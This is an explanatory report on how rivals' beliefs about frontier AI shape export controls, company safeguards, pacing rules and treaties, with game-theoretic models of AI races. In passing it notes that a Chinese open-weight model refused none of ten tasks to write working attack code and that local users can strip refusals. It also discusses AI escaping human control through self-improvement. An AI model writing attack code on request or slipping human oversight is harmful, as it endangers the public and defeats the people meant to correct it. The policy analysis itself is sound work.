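# Rivals' awareness of the stakes and the design of restrictions on frontier AI

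## The competitors and the restrictions at issue

The states and companies competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) also write most of the rules that restrain it. This creates a governance problem, because each rule depends on a guess about how well rivals understand what advanced AI could bring. The guess rarely appears in the text of the rule. A government that cuts off chip sales to a rival has to guess what the rival would have done with the chips and what it will conclude from the refusal. A company that holds back a model has to guess whether its competitors will use the time to overtake it. These guesses matter most between the United States and China, whose companies build the strongest models, but American companies also have to make them about one another.

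### Who competes

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software and answering questions about biology, unlike a model that only recognises faces. A model can be the best of its kind and still be behind the frontier, because the frontier moves. For example, the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run on their own machines. GLM-5.2's overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which the American company OpenAI had released six months earlier.

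American companies make the most capable AI models. Epoch AI, a research group that scores models on a common index, found that every frontier model from 2023 to about the start of 2026 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen months. The main American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Their closest Chinese competitors are Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and the e-commerce group Alibaba.

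The Chinese companies' lag during 2026 varied by month and by skill. In April CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July Moonshot's Kimi K3 entered the testing firm Artificial Analysis's ranking in third place, and Axios suggested in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that the lead of six to twelve months that had reassured Washington might have collapsed. By mid-September K3 was ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

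On November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China declared that the assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer held in critical areas of national security, especially cybersecurity. A week later, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. These assessments can both be right because the committees were chiefly concerned with cyber skills. They relied on an American developer's report that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had seemed too dangerous for general release five months before. CAISI had already found the same unevenness in GLM-5.2, which lagged by six months overall but by only about four in cyber work. CAISI also compares publicly released models,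 so its figures leave out whatever companies keep in-house.

Analysts disagree about how the Chinese companies stay this close with fewer chips. The House committees attribute much of the apparent progress to distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, puts more weight on openness, arguing that most Chinese labs publish their models, users around the world adopt them cheaply, and wide use speeds up improvement. The disagreement matters in practice because a ban on chip sales does little to stop distillation.

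Both governments are involved. The House committees say that Chinese state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help the leading developers keep operating despite heavy losses, and that the State Council has ordered the construction of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The US government leaves development to private companies, but it controls which chips may be exported and tests Chinese and American models through CAISI. In late September it also gathered the heads of the leading companies at the White House to sign safety promises.

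### What they are competing for

The scarce input is *compute*, the computing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI. Training GPT-4 in 2023 took roughly 25,000 such chips, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. By 2030 a single frontier model might take millions. Harithas projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million, but thought national totals were the wrong thing to watch. Even with fewer chips nationally, a Chinese company could match the leading American training runs if it had enough chips in one place or under its control. Developers can also rent chips, sometimes from a data centre in a third country, so a rule about compute has to deal with access as well as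 sales.

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. It could do almost any desk job, from tax law to bridge design, about as well as a competent person. Harithas describes a view among strategic planners that the first country to build AGI "will usher in the hundred-year dynasty". Chips became a matter of national security far more because of that expectation than because of the chip trade itself.

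*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than any person or organisation in nearly every field. The best human chess players have been unable to match the best programs for about twenty years, however much they prepare. A superintelligence would have a similar advantage in engineering, military planning and persuasion too. The word has also become a political label. The promises signed at the White House are called an accord on "Super Intelligence", although they concern the frontier systems that companies are building now.

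One route from present models to either of these is *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to build the next, better AI. One form of it is already routine. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, noted in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models write most of the code at major AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) named AI's growing part in building its successors as the main reason progress had sped up so sharply since the summer. Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds treat self-improvement as a spectrum in *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group's December 2026 study of US technology controls. They place "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors with no human contribution, at the far end of that spectrum, and judge that it is not yet possible but may be getting close.

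Full self-improvement might give the front-runner a decisive lead, or its effects might spread gradually. Goujon and Reynolds regard this uncertainty as fundamental to the argument over controls. If the effects spread gradually, a competitor six months behind stays roughly six months behind or catches up. If the leader's models improve themselves at a pace nobody else can match, a six-month lead could decide the contest. A government's view on this will affect how much it thinks a month of delay matters, to itself and to its rival.

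### Four kinds of restriction

A *restriction* is any rule that limits who may build, buy or use frontier AI, or how fast developers may improve it. The four kinds at issue differ mainly in who imposes them and on whom.

An *export control* is a state's rule that certain goods, software or services may go to certain users abroad only with a licence, or not at all. The state has no authority over the foreign buyers, so it restricts them by penalising sellers who break the rule. For years, US-led controls have kept the most advanced chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. A US rule of November 2026 extended the approach to Chinese developers who rent American computing power in overseas data centres. China can use export controls too, and the House committees cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its own most advanced models.

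A *safeguard* is a measure that a developer imposes on itself to prevent its model from causing harm, such as testing, limits on access or security. The White House accord belongs mostly in this category. Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Washington was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, but it would then bind only companies that the US government can regulate. A safeguard at one company also does not restrict a competitor's model. When CAISI gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2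 ten tasks that involved writing working attack code, the model refused none of them. Users who run the model on their own machines can also bypass any refusals that Z.ai does build in.

*Speed limits* are required delays or caps on how fast a developer may improve its models, and their supporters often call them pacing. A company can adopt one alone, or a legislature can impose one on every developer in the country. In November 2026 Anthropic announced a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help to improve the next, while Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days for a future law, as Parekh (2026) recounted in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. The difference gives some idea of how much longer a company thinks it can wait when its competitors have to wait too. Pacing in Amodei's sense means allowing time to make a model safe and for outsiders to confirm that the developer has done so, without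 halting training.

The last kind is the *agreement between states*, in which governments bind each other and each then binds its own companies. It is the only one of the four that could slow American and Chinese developers by mutual consent. It is also the hardest to enforce, because no authority stands above the parties and each must find a way to verify that the other is complying. Little of this kind exists so far. Around Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) applauded these steps, though a hotline does not limit what anyone may build.

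### The question

A US official drafting a rule to keep a new generation of AI chips out of China can estimate how many chips Chinese companies will lose, how many they will smuggle, and how many they can make at home. Chinese leaders' existing beliefs about chips are much harder to estimate, and the merits of the rule depend on them.

The same restriction on AI chip exports can have different long-term effects depending on how important rivals already think chips are. If they regard chips as decisive, and are already buying all they can get and paying for their own factories, the rule reduces their supply and they learn nothing new from it. If they see chips as useful but not worth a national effort, the immediate effect on supply is the same, but they also learn that the leading country in the field considers chips important enough to forgo sales and risk a diplomatic quarrel. They may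 then start spending on a domestic supply years earlier than they otherwise would have.

If the official holds back the rule for fear of what China might learn from it, but China learned it long ago, the delay gives up months of lead for nothing. But if China's government was paying little attention, issuing the rule may prompt it to start the programme that the official hoped to delay.

The other restrictions raise versions of the same question. A company considering a safeguard that would delay it by a month needs to know whether its competitors would see the delay as an opportunity. A legislature considering a speed limit needs to know whether developers abroad would also slow down. According to Rhodium Group, some American advocates of pacing have concluded that the United States can pace itself only if China is slower too, so they want tighter chip controls. A rival government that is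 unaware of frontier AI's power may be a convenient target for a quiet chip rule. But its ignorance hinders diplomacy if it is also unaware of the danger, because it then has no reason to sign an agreement.

There are two main answers. One is to *assume* that the rival fully understands the stakes, and to write each rule as though the rival already knows whatever the rule might reveal. Harithas's paper points in this direction when it warns Americans against casting China as "a static and predictable foil" and asks them to reason from the position of a Chinese planner. The other is to *discount* the rival's awareness, judging from the evidence that it understands less or is pursuing something else, and to count what it might learn from a rule as a drawback of that rule. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* can be used to support this answer, since it argues that industry constraints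 and Beijing's own priorities have led Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of progress. Some who take this second view also worry that a government treated as though it were racing may decide to start.

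## What it means for a rival to understand the stakes

People who say that a rival government "understands the stakes" of AI may mean one of four things: that it expects very capable AI soon, that it thinks the leader will gain decisive power, that it thinks the technology could escape human control, or that it has worked out what its competitors are doing. A government can hold any one of these beliefs without the other three. Each belief leads to different conduct, so an official trying to predict how the Chinese government will react to a chip rule needs to know which ones it holds.

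"Understanding" is a slightly misleading word because it implies that the beliefs are true, and experts dispute all of them. Their truth matters less for predicting what a government will do. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that states base their decisions on how they perceive a risk, whatever the risk really is.

### Four separate beliefs

To believe that very capable AI is *near* is to expect AGI, or something stronger, within years rather than decades. This forecast leaves open who will benefit. A government could expect such AI by 2030 and still assume that every country will soon have it, as every country has electricity. *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) quotes Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, who argued that Chinese teams can rapidly copy a technical path once someone has shown that it works. On that view, a country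 gains little by getting there first.

*Belief in the prize* is the belief that whoever leads in advanced AI gains decisive economic or military power. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a strict version, the "decisive strategic advantage", in which whoever controls the most powerful systems can use them to take control of everyone else. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, appears to hold something close to this view. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), summarised Bessent's position as a fear that a superintelligent China could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities. Sheehan doubts this and reports that nuclear security specialists do too. Roussel and colleagues treat the prize as a matter of degree, placing the winner's advantage on a scale from 0, where winning brings no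 advantage, to 1, where the winner takes everything. A government can also believe that the prize is large but forty years away, and so might fund university research without intervening in the chip market.

*Belief in the danger* is the belief that advanced AI could escape control or cause catastrophe, whoever builds it. A government that fears only what its rival would do with superintelligence believes in the prize, but not in the danger. Roussel and colleagues treat loss of control as a harm to both sides. They allow that harm to be larger than the whole value of winning, since a winner that loses control of its own system may not survive to benefit.

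Outsiders can also mistake a more ordinary fear for the fear of rogue AI. Columnist Catherine Thorbecke argued in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing worries less about rogue AI than about people using AI to tear society apart. A government worried about such misuse might censor chatbots strictly and have no interest in a treaty on superintelligence. But a government can have both fears. A day earlier, the same newspaper reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers describe.

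*Belief about the rival* is what one competitor thinks the other believes, intends and is able to do. It can exist without the other three. The Wire China reported that the Trump administration seemed more sceptical of AGI than its predecessor but still talked about AI as a zero-sum race with China. This belief can decide policy by itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, though they consider such certainty implausible.

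People can believe in the prize without believing in the danger, or the reverse, but the reasons for the two beliefs overlap. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when its makers would be most likely to lose control of it. If they are right, a government that expects such an advantage should also believe in the danger, but governments are often inconsistent, so it may not. The argument is also weaker for milder beliefs about the prize, such as the expectation that a modest lead in AI will bring a lasting advantage in cyberattacks.

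### What prize and danger predict together

A government that believes advanced AI offers decisive power, but doesn't believe it is dangerous, should race to build it. By delaying, it would lose a chance at that power and gain nothing it values, so it will treat safety testing as overhead and a rival's pause as a chance to get ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which expresses this belief without qualification.

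A government that holds both beliefs should *race with care*, because it wants to be first and to survive being first. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed in 2024 that the United States build up a healthy lead and then "cash in" part of it on safety work when the systems became dangerous. Such a government's behaviour is the hardest to predict, because how much care it takes depends on how much it fears losing control compared with falling behind. Rendall and colleagues cite a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that considers the danger great enough comes to prefer a pause.

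A government that believes frontier AI is dangerous but sees little to gain from winning the race is likely to seek limits. It would have a great deal to lose from anyone's mistake, so it would ask for treaties, inspections and shared safety research, and would probably be sincere.

A government with neither belief will treat AI as *ordinary industry*. It subsidises factories that adopt AI, regulates harm to consumers and worries about jobs. Chan thinks Chinese policymakers see AI roughly this way, and compares this with their approach to the internet, which nobody "won". Such a government may still compete fiercely for customers and talk about leading the world, as governments do about cars and batteries.

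All four predictions assume that the government thinks powerful AI is fairly near. If it does not, it will probably behave like a government with neither belief. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to doubt at first that powerful AI is near, since people with no concrete experience of superintelligence tend to dismiss it as science fiction. A foreign chip ban could change such a government's mind about the prize while giving it little evidence of the danger, which would push it towards racing rather than a treaty.

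### "AGI-pilled" but not "ASI-pilled"

Many American discussions of China replace all of this with a single slang term, *AGI-pilled*. To be "pilled" is to have converted to a view, and an AGI-pilled person or government expects AGI soon and acts on that expectation. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, defined the term more carefully in a debate it staged in early 2025 between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic". Under its definition, to be AGI-pilled is to believe that AI able to surpass people in essentially all relevant mental work is likely within years, a belief that justifies large-scale investment. Thompson instead calls a country AGI-pilled if its government and laboratories devote significant money and compute to building a machine smarter than human experts. A laboratory that is sure AGI is coming but cannot get the chips would meet ChinaTalk's definition but might not meet Thompson's.

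In both versions, the term mainly describes a belief that advanced AI is near. It doesn't specify whether the believer expects a decisive advantage, a catastrophe or just a very profitable business.

Some observers distinguish expecting AGI from expecting artificial superintelligence (ASI). In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) suggests that Chinese AI companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they expect machines to become as capable as people but not to far surpass them soon after. Yicai Global's *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?*, a Chinese commentary from August 2026, likewise treats going from AGI to superintelligence as a separate step with numerous obstacles. The distinction matters because the strongest arguments for both the prize and the danger concern systems well beyond human ability. A company that expects only AGI can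 reasonably think that a competitor's lead is temporary and that engineers will keep control.

People who agree that AI will improve itself can also picture the process differently. According to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Chinese scientists increasingly see self-improvement as a path to AGI, but they expect it to come through contact with the physical world instead of a sudden explosion in software. Progress of that kind would be more gradual, which makes the stakes look smaller.

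### Whose belief counts

In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian advises anyone asking how AGI-pilled China is to first settle what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China. A country's founders, investors, ministries and head of state may believe different things and control different resources.

A founder can commit a company to pursuing AGI. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024 that AGI was the firm's destination, and he could act on that without persuading outside investors because DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer, was then supplying all the money. But he could not order other companies to hand over their chips. Founders can also believe in the danger. Li (2026) reported in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, sees self-improving AI as both a critical route to AGI and a new risk to human oversight. Tang's view is at most weak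 evidence of the Chinese state's view.

Ministries' budgets are often small. ChinaTalk's Skeptic noted that when China's industry ministry listed AGI in a funding round, the projects aimed at data centres with just 1,024 chips, and the ministry put AGI in the same list as the metaverse. Only the top leadership can pool the country's chips, close its models to foreigners or sign a treaty.

For the purpose of designing a restriction, a government believes something when the officials who can commit its money, chips and legal powers believe it firmly enough to act on it. If companies are rich enough, leaders who hold the belief can start a race without those officials. Amazon spent $77.8 billion on capital investment in 2024, more than four times the yearly rate Alibaba promised in its record 2025 investment plan.

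### Indicators and hard cases

Nobody can observe a government's beliefs directly, so Chan suggests watching whether it rushes to import the best chips, centralises compute, and pushes its companies to stop publishing their models. Other observers rely on spending, speeches and the treatment of researchers. Each of these signs can be explained without a belief in a decisive prize or in loss of control.

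| Observation | What it may indicate | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| High total spending on AI | Belief in the prize | Growth, jobs, ordinary military needs |
| State pools chips for one training effort | Belief that AI is near and the prize large | A wish to stop wasting scattered capacity |
| Rush to import foreign chips | The same | Commercial demand |
| Closed models, secrecy | Belief in the prize | Fear of misuse, trade secrets |
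| Travel limits on researchers | The state sees their knowledge as strategic | Fear of poaching, general security rules |
| Speeches about AGI | Any of the four beliefs | Ambiguous words, an audience to please |
| Proposals for joint limits | Belief in the danger | A wish to slow down the leader |

The absence of a sign can also mislead. The US government has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions and leaves most AI compute in private hands. A Chinese analyst who applied Chan's first two tests to Washington might decide that America was not racing, even though American companies are building enormous data centres. Rendall and colleagues do conclude from the chip sales that the government has not consistently acted as if it were racing.

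Total spending on AI cannot distinguish a state racing to build AGI from one that spends heavily purely for growth. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan of support for AI over five years, about $28 billion a year. ChinaTalk's Believer cited this as a sign of commitment, but the Skeptic replied that the money also covered robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) looked at similar state programmes and saw a drive for AGI behind the talk of practical applications, while Rinehart (2025), in *China's AI Strategy*, saw a push for adoption. How the money is spent is more informative. Training a single model on a cluster of 100,000 chips suggests a belief about AGI, whereas spreading the same chips over hospitals, factories and city governments suggests a growth policy. But this test assumes that AGI will come from ever-larger models, so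 it can miss other approaches. Chan mentions a state-run institute in Beijing that pursues AGI by imitating the brain, which may need no giant cluster. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned in 2025 that the United States lacked a reliable system for tracking China's AI progress.

A state may instead understand the stakes but lack chips. The Believer argues that China would build giant clusters if export controls did not prevent it, so the absence of such clusters doesn't prove that China fails to see the stakes. The best evidence is what the state does with the chips it can get. The Skeptic points to an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several giant clusters, but left them in small and often underused ones. This suggests that China lacks belief more than hardware. Chan's import test is less decisive than it seems, because a government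 that believed strongly in the prize and expected America to cut it off might refuse foreign chips in order to build up its own suppliers. A state's diplomacy is also evidence. Rinehart recounts a question from Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon, who said that in Xi Jinping's place the American lead would seem "nearly intolerable". A leader who felt that way and could not buy chips would presumably make trouble over chip supplies or Taiwan, for instance.

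If a state hides its effort, its speeches and published budgets become useless as evidence. Chan doubts that Beijing has a secret programme, partly because a government hiding its interest in AGI would probably stop company bosses from talking about it. This is only moderately persuasive, since companies that talk openly about AGI could also be good cover. Physical signs are harder to fake. Data centres need land and power, and chips that the state takes from large companies leave those companies with fewer for their own business. Closed models might also be a sign, but they can be ambiguous. The limits on foreign access that Chinese regulators were reportedly considering in July 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, might be meant to guard a strategic advantage or to keep the models away from hackers. Travel limits on researchers are ambiguous too, but they would be stronger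 evidence if they applied only to people working on the largest models and coincided with a sudden drop in publications.

The last case is a company whose *talk of AGI is aimed at investors*. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, declared AGI a near certainty and superintelligence the step after it. In *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, Afra took this as a real change in how Chinese companies talk. The editor who introduced the column found Wu sincere but thought the rise in Alibaba's share price explained more, and Alibaba does sell the cloud computing that Wu said the future would require. The term is also used loosely. Qian describes a Chinese online guide called "Way to AGI" that had attracted over two million visitors, though only two of its several hundred documents discussed AGI as a concept. In official Chinese the usual term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", but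 the latest Five-Year Plan lists it separately from general-purpose large models, which makes it harder to argue that the plan means only general-purpose AI.

Private remarks are better evidence of a company's beliefs than a keynote, but sometimes only slightly. Thompson cites a leaked transcript from May 2026 in which Liang Wenfeng reaffirmed DeepSeek's commitment to AGI. The meeting was closed to the public, but he was speaking to investors. Stronger evidence would be a company giving up revenue to act on its belief, for example by training its next model on chips it could have rented to customers.

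## How beliefs about a rival change the risks in models of a race

Economists and political scientists study races with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The modeller gives each competitor a level of ability, a set of options and a payoff for each outcome, then works out what each would do if it expected the others to act in their own interests. The numbers are invented, so they cannot be used to estimate the real probability of disaster. The models are useful for studying *racing dynamics*, the process by which fear of losing to a rival leads each competitor to move faster or accept more risk than it otherwise would. They show how this process changes when competitors know more or less about each other.

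### Capability, safety and enmity

Much of the later work builds on a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a *capability*, c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a *safety level*, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. For example, a team with capability 1.2 and total safety scores 0.2, so it loses to a team with capability 0.9 and a safety level of 0.5, which scores 0.4.

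The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. Here e is *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A government can have high enmity without hating the winner if it strongly believes in the prize and so thinks that coming second would leave it at the winner's mercy.

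Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices at which no team could do better by changing only its own. They do this under three information conditions. With *no information*, teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. The authors think AI research was close to this, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build. With *private information*, each team knows only its own capability. With *public information*, everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these disaster risks:

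| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity makes the race safer, because a team that is less bothered by losing will take fewer risks to win. Risk also falls as μ, the spread in skill between teams, rises, because a team then gains little by skimping on precautions.

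Extra teams usually increase the risk. With an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk under no information from zero to 60%. But under private information, extra teams can reduce the risk when skill matters a great deal. At an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, it falls from 3% with two teams to about 1% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) supports the general finding through a different mechanism. It models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and finds that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts them towards speed.

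The authors were surprised to find that, in every row of the table, the race is safest when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own. A team that doesn't know whether it is ahead can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race or just endanger a race it was going to win anyway. Once teams know their own capabilities (private information), the weak ones take risks to make up for their weakness. Once they also know each other's (public information), the leader takes risks whenever another team is close behind. Public information is at least as dangerous as private information when enmity is high, but it is safer at an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1.

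### How a close second makes the leader cut corners

The public condition is easiest to follow with two teams. Suppose the leader's capability exceeds the laggard's by D, and the leader chooses safety level s. To overtake, the laggard must set its own safety just below s − D. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − D, which is also its payoff from overtaking. If it stays behind, it receives (1 − e)s, the leader's chance of success multiplied by what a rival's success is worth to it. So the laggard overtakes only if

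s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader can therefore keep its safety as high as D/e without losing the race, and has no reason to go lower. This matches Armstrong and colleagues' formula for the top team. With a lead (D) of 0.3 and an enmity (e) of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the risk of disaster is 0.4. The laggard would have to drop its safety to 0.3 to win, for a payoff of 0.3. Its payoff from staying behind is also 0.3, half of the leader's safety of 0.6, so the laggard gains nothing by overtaking.

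*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) derives the same formula as a special case of a broader model, and also derives the laggard's choice. The laggard sets its safety at 0.3, just low enough to win if the leader became any more careful. The leader thus runs a 40% risk of disaster to hold off a competitor that never wins. A longer lead would let the leader be safer, and at this level of enmity a lead of 0.5 would let it be completely safe.

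### An illustration: a leader unsure what its rival understands

Both teams in that example know what winning is worth. The variation below drops that assumption but keeps the lead of 0.3 and the enmity of 0.5. It is not in the paper by Armstrong and colleagues.

The leader chooses its safety level first and cannot change it afterwards. It assigns probability q to the laggard being aware of the prize, in which case the laggard will undercut the leader's safety level if it would benefit. An unaware laggard behaves as though its enmity were zero, so it never cuts safety to get ahead.

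If the leader chooses total safety and the laggard is unaware, the leader wins and receives 1. An aware laggard would drop its safety to just under 0.7 and win, leaving the leader with half of 0.7, or 0.35. If q is the probability that the laggard is aware, the leader therefore receives 1 − 0.65q on average from total safety. With a safety level of 0.6, it receives 0.6 whether or not the laggard is aware. Levels between 0.6 and 1 are worse than total safety because an aware laggard would undercut them too, and levels below 0.6 reduce safety with no benefit. The leader does better to stay fully safe as long as q is below about 0.62.

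If the leader stays fully safe, a disaster can happen only if the laggard is aware and undercuts it, so the total risk is 0.3q, where q is the probability that the laggard is aware. If the leader cuts its safety to 0.6, the risk is 40% whether or not the laggard is aware. The leader makes that cut once its estimate of q crosses 0.62, and the risk jumps from about 18% to 40%. Even if the laggard were certain to be aware, staying fully safe would carry a lower risk, 30%, but the leader would lose the race. A leader that assumes awareness therefore protects its lead by increasing the risk to everyone. The increase is largest when the assumption is wrong. If only one rival in ten were aware, staying fully safe would carry a risk of 3%, compared with 40% if the leader cut its safety.

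This result depends on the lead being fairly short. With a lead of 0.4, the leader needs to lower its safety only to 0.8 to be secure, which creates a 20% risk. An aware laggard would have to cut its safety to 0.6 to overtake a fully safe leader. If the laggard is more likely than not to be aware, the leader therefore reduces the total risk by giving up some safety. The lead also affects what counts as awareness. A laggard undercuts a fully safe leader only if its enmity is greater than the lead, D, so a rival that sees a modest prize may act like one that sees none.

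So far, an aware laggard has understood the danger as well as the prize. Suppose instead that it believes in the prize but thinks AI is perfectly safe, and so drops its safety to zero. The risk of disaster for each combination is then:

| Leader's safety | Laggard sees no prize | Laggard sees prize and danger | Laggard sees prize only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
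| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

A leader must cut its safety to 0.3 to stay ahead of a laggard that sees only the prize. If the leader wrongly assumes that the laggard fully understands the stakes and stops at 0.6, it loses the race and disaster is certain. Disaster is certain only under the extreme assumption that the laggard abandons every precaution, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on that assumption. A rival is less likely to undercut the leader's safety if it is persuaded of the danger, and more likely to do so if it is persuaded of the prize.

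### Decisiveness and luck

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu and colleagues add it through a number they call *decisiveness*, m. Two states choose safety levels as before, and each state's performance is its capability minus its safety. State 1's chance of winning is

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

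where k₁ and k₂ are the two performances and e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. Suppose one state leads by 0.3 in performance. At a decisiveness of 1 it wins 57% of the time, little better than a coin toss. At 6 it wins 86% of the time, and at 20 it almost always wins. Decisiveness is low when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when the remaining steps are clear and more effort reliably brings the goal closer.

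More decisive races are generally more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove this for states that know nobody's capability and for states that know only their own, except where the risk is zero. When every state's capability is public, they prove only that the risk is higher when decisiveness is unlimited than when it is close to zero.

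In the model, revealing capabilities has two opposing effects. If two states discover that they are far apart, the laggard has little hope of catching up and both can be careful. If they discover that they are close, they may cut safety drastically to get ahead. Decisiveness (m) determines which effect is stronger. In the main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information when m is above about 6, and safer below that. When m is low, luck matters a lot, and even states that know they are level gain little by cutting corners, so they stop doing it. A state that knows only that it is weak is slower to change its behaviour.

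This finding usefully corrects the idea that secrecy makes races safer. Armstrong and colleagues had assumed the most decisive race possible, in which secrecy looks best. It is much harder to say whether AI is decisive enough for secrecy to reduce risk. The later paper acknowledges that decisiveness is difficult to measure. It infers decisiveness from how sure participants sound about future progress, and illustrates its results with a handful of weapons programmes and the space race. By that standard AI has probably become more decisive, since developers now speak with some confidence about what more compute will achieve. But confident talk can also be hype, and the paper warns that believing hype about fast, certain progress may raise risk unnecessarily.

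In the basic model, only the winner's precautions count. In one extension, both states run dangerous tests, so each benefits less from its own care and both become more reckless. In another, states differ in how bad they consider a disaster, and a state that cares a lot about avoiding one still lowers its own safety when it faces a rival that cares less.

### Differing beliefs about danger

Few recent models include a real disagreement about the stakes, though one by Roussel and colleagues comes close. Each state in their model either pauses, which is completely safe, or races, which carries a 15% chance of a catastrophic loss of control if it wins. Suppose two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty. By the model's formulas, a state will pause alongside a pausing rival if it thinks losing control would be more than about 1.6 times as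 bad as winning would be good, but it will pause alone only if it puts that ratio above about 8.9.

Between those thresholds, what a state does depends on what it expects the other to do, a situation the paper calls "Trust". The paper assumes that catastrophe would be equally bad for both states and leaves differing beliefs to future work, but its formulas imply that such differences could change what a state does. A state that puts the harm from catastrophe at five times the value of the prize would pause with a rival that shared its view. It would race against a rival that considered the harm only equal to the prize, because that rival would race whatever the other state did. In another case, "Subversion", a cautious leader pauses while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. This can happen even when the two agree about the danger, because the leader has less to gain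 from racing.

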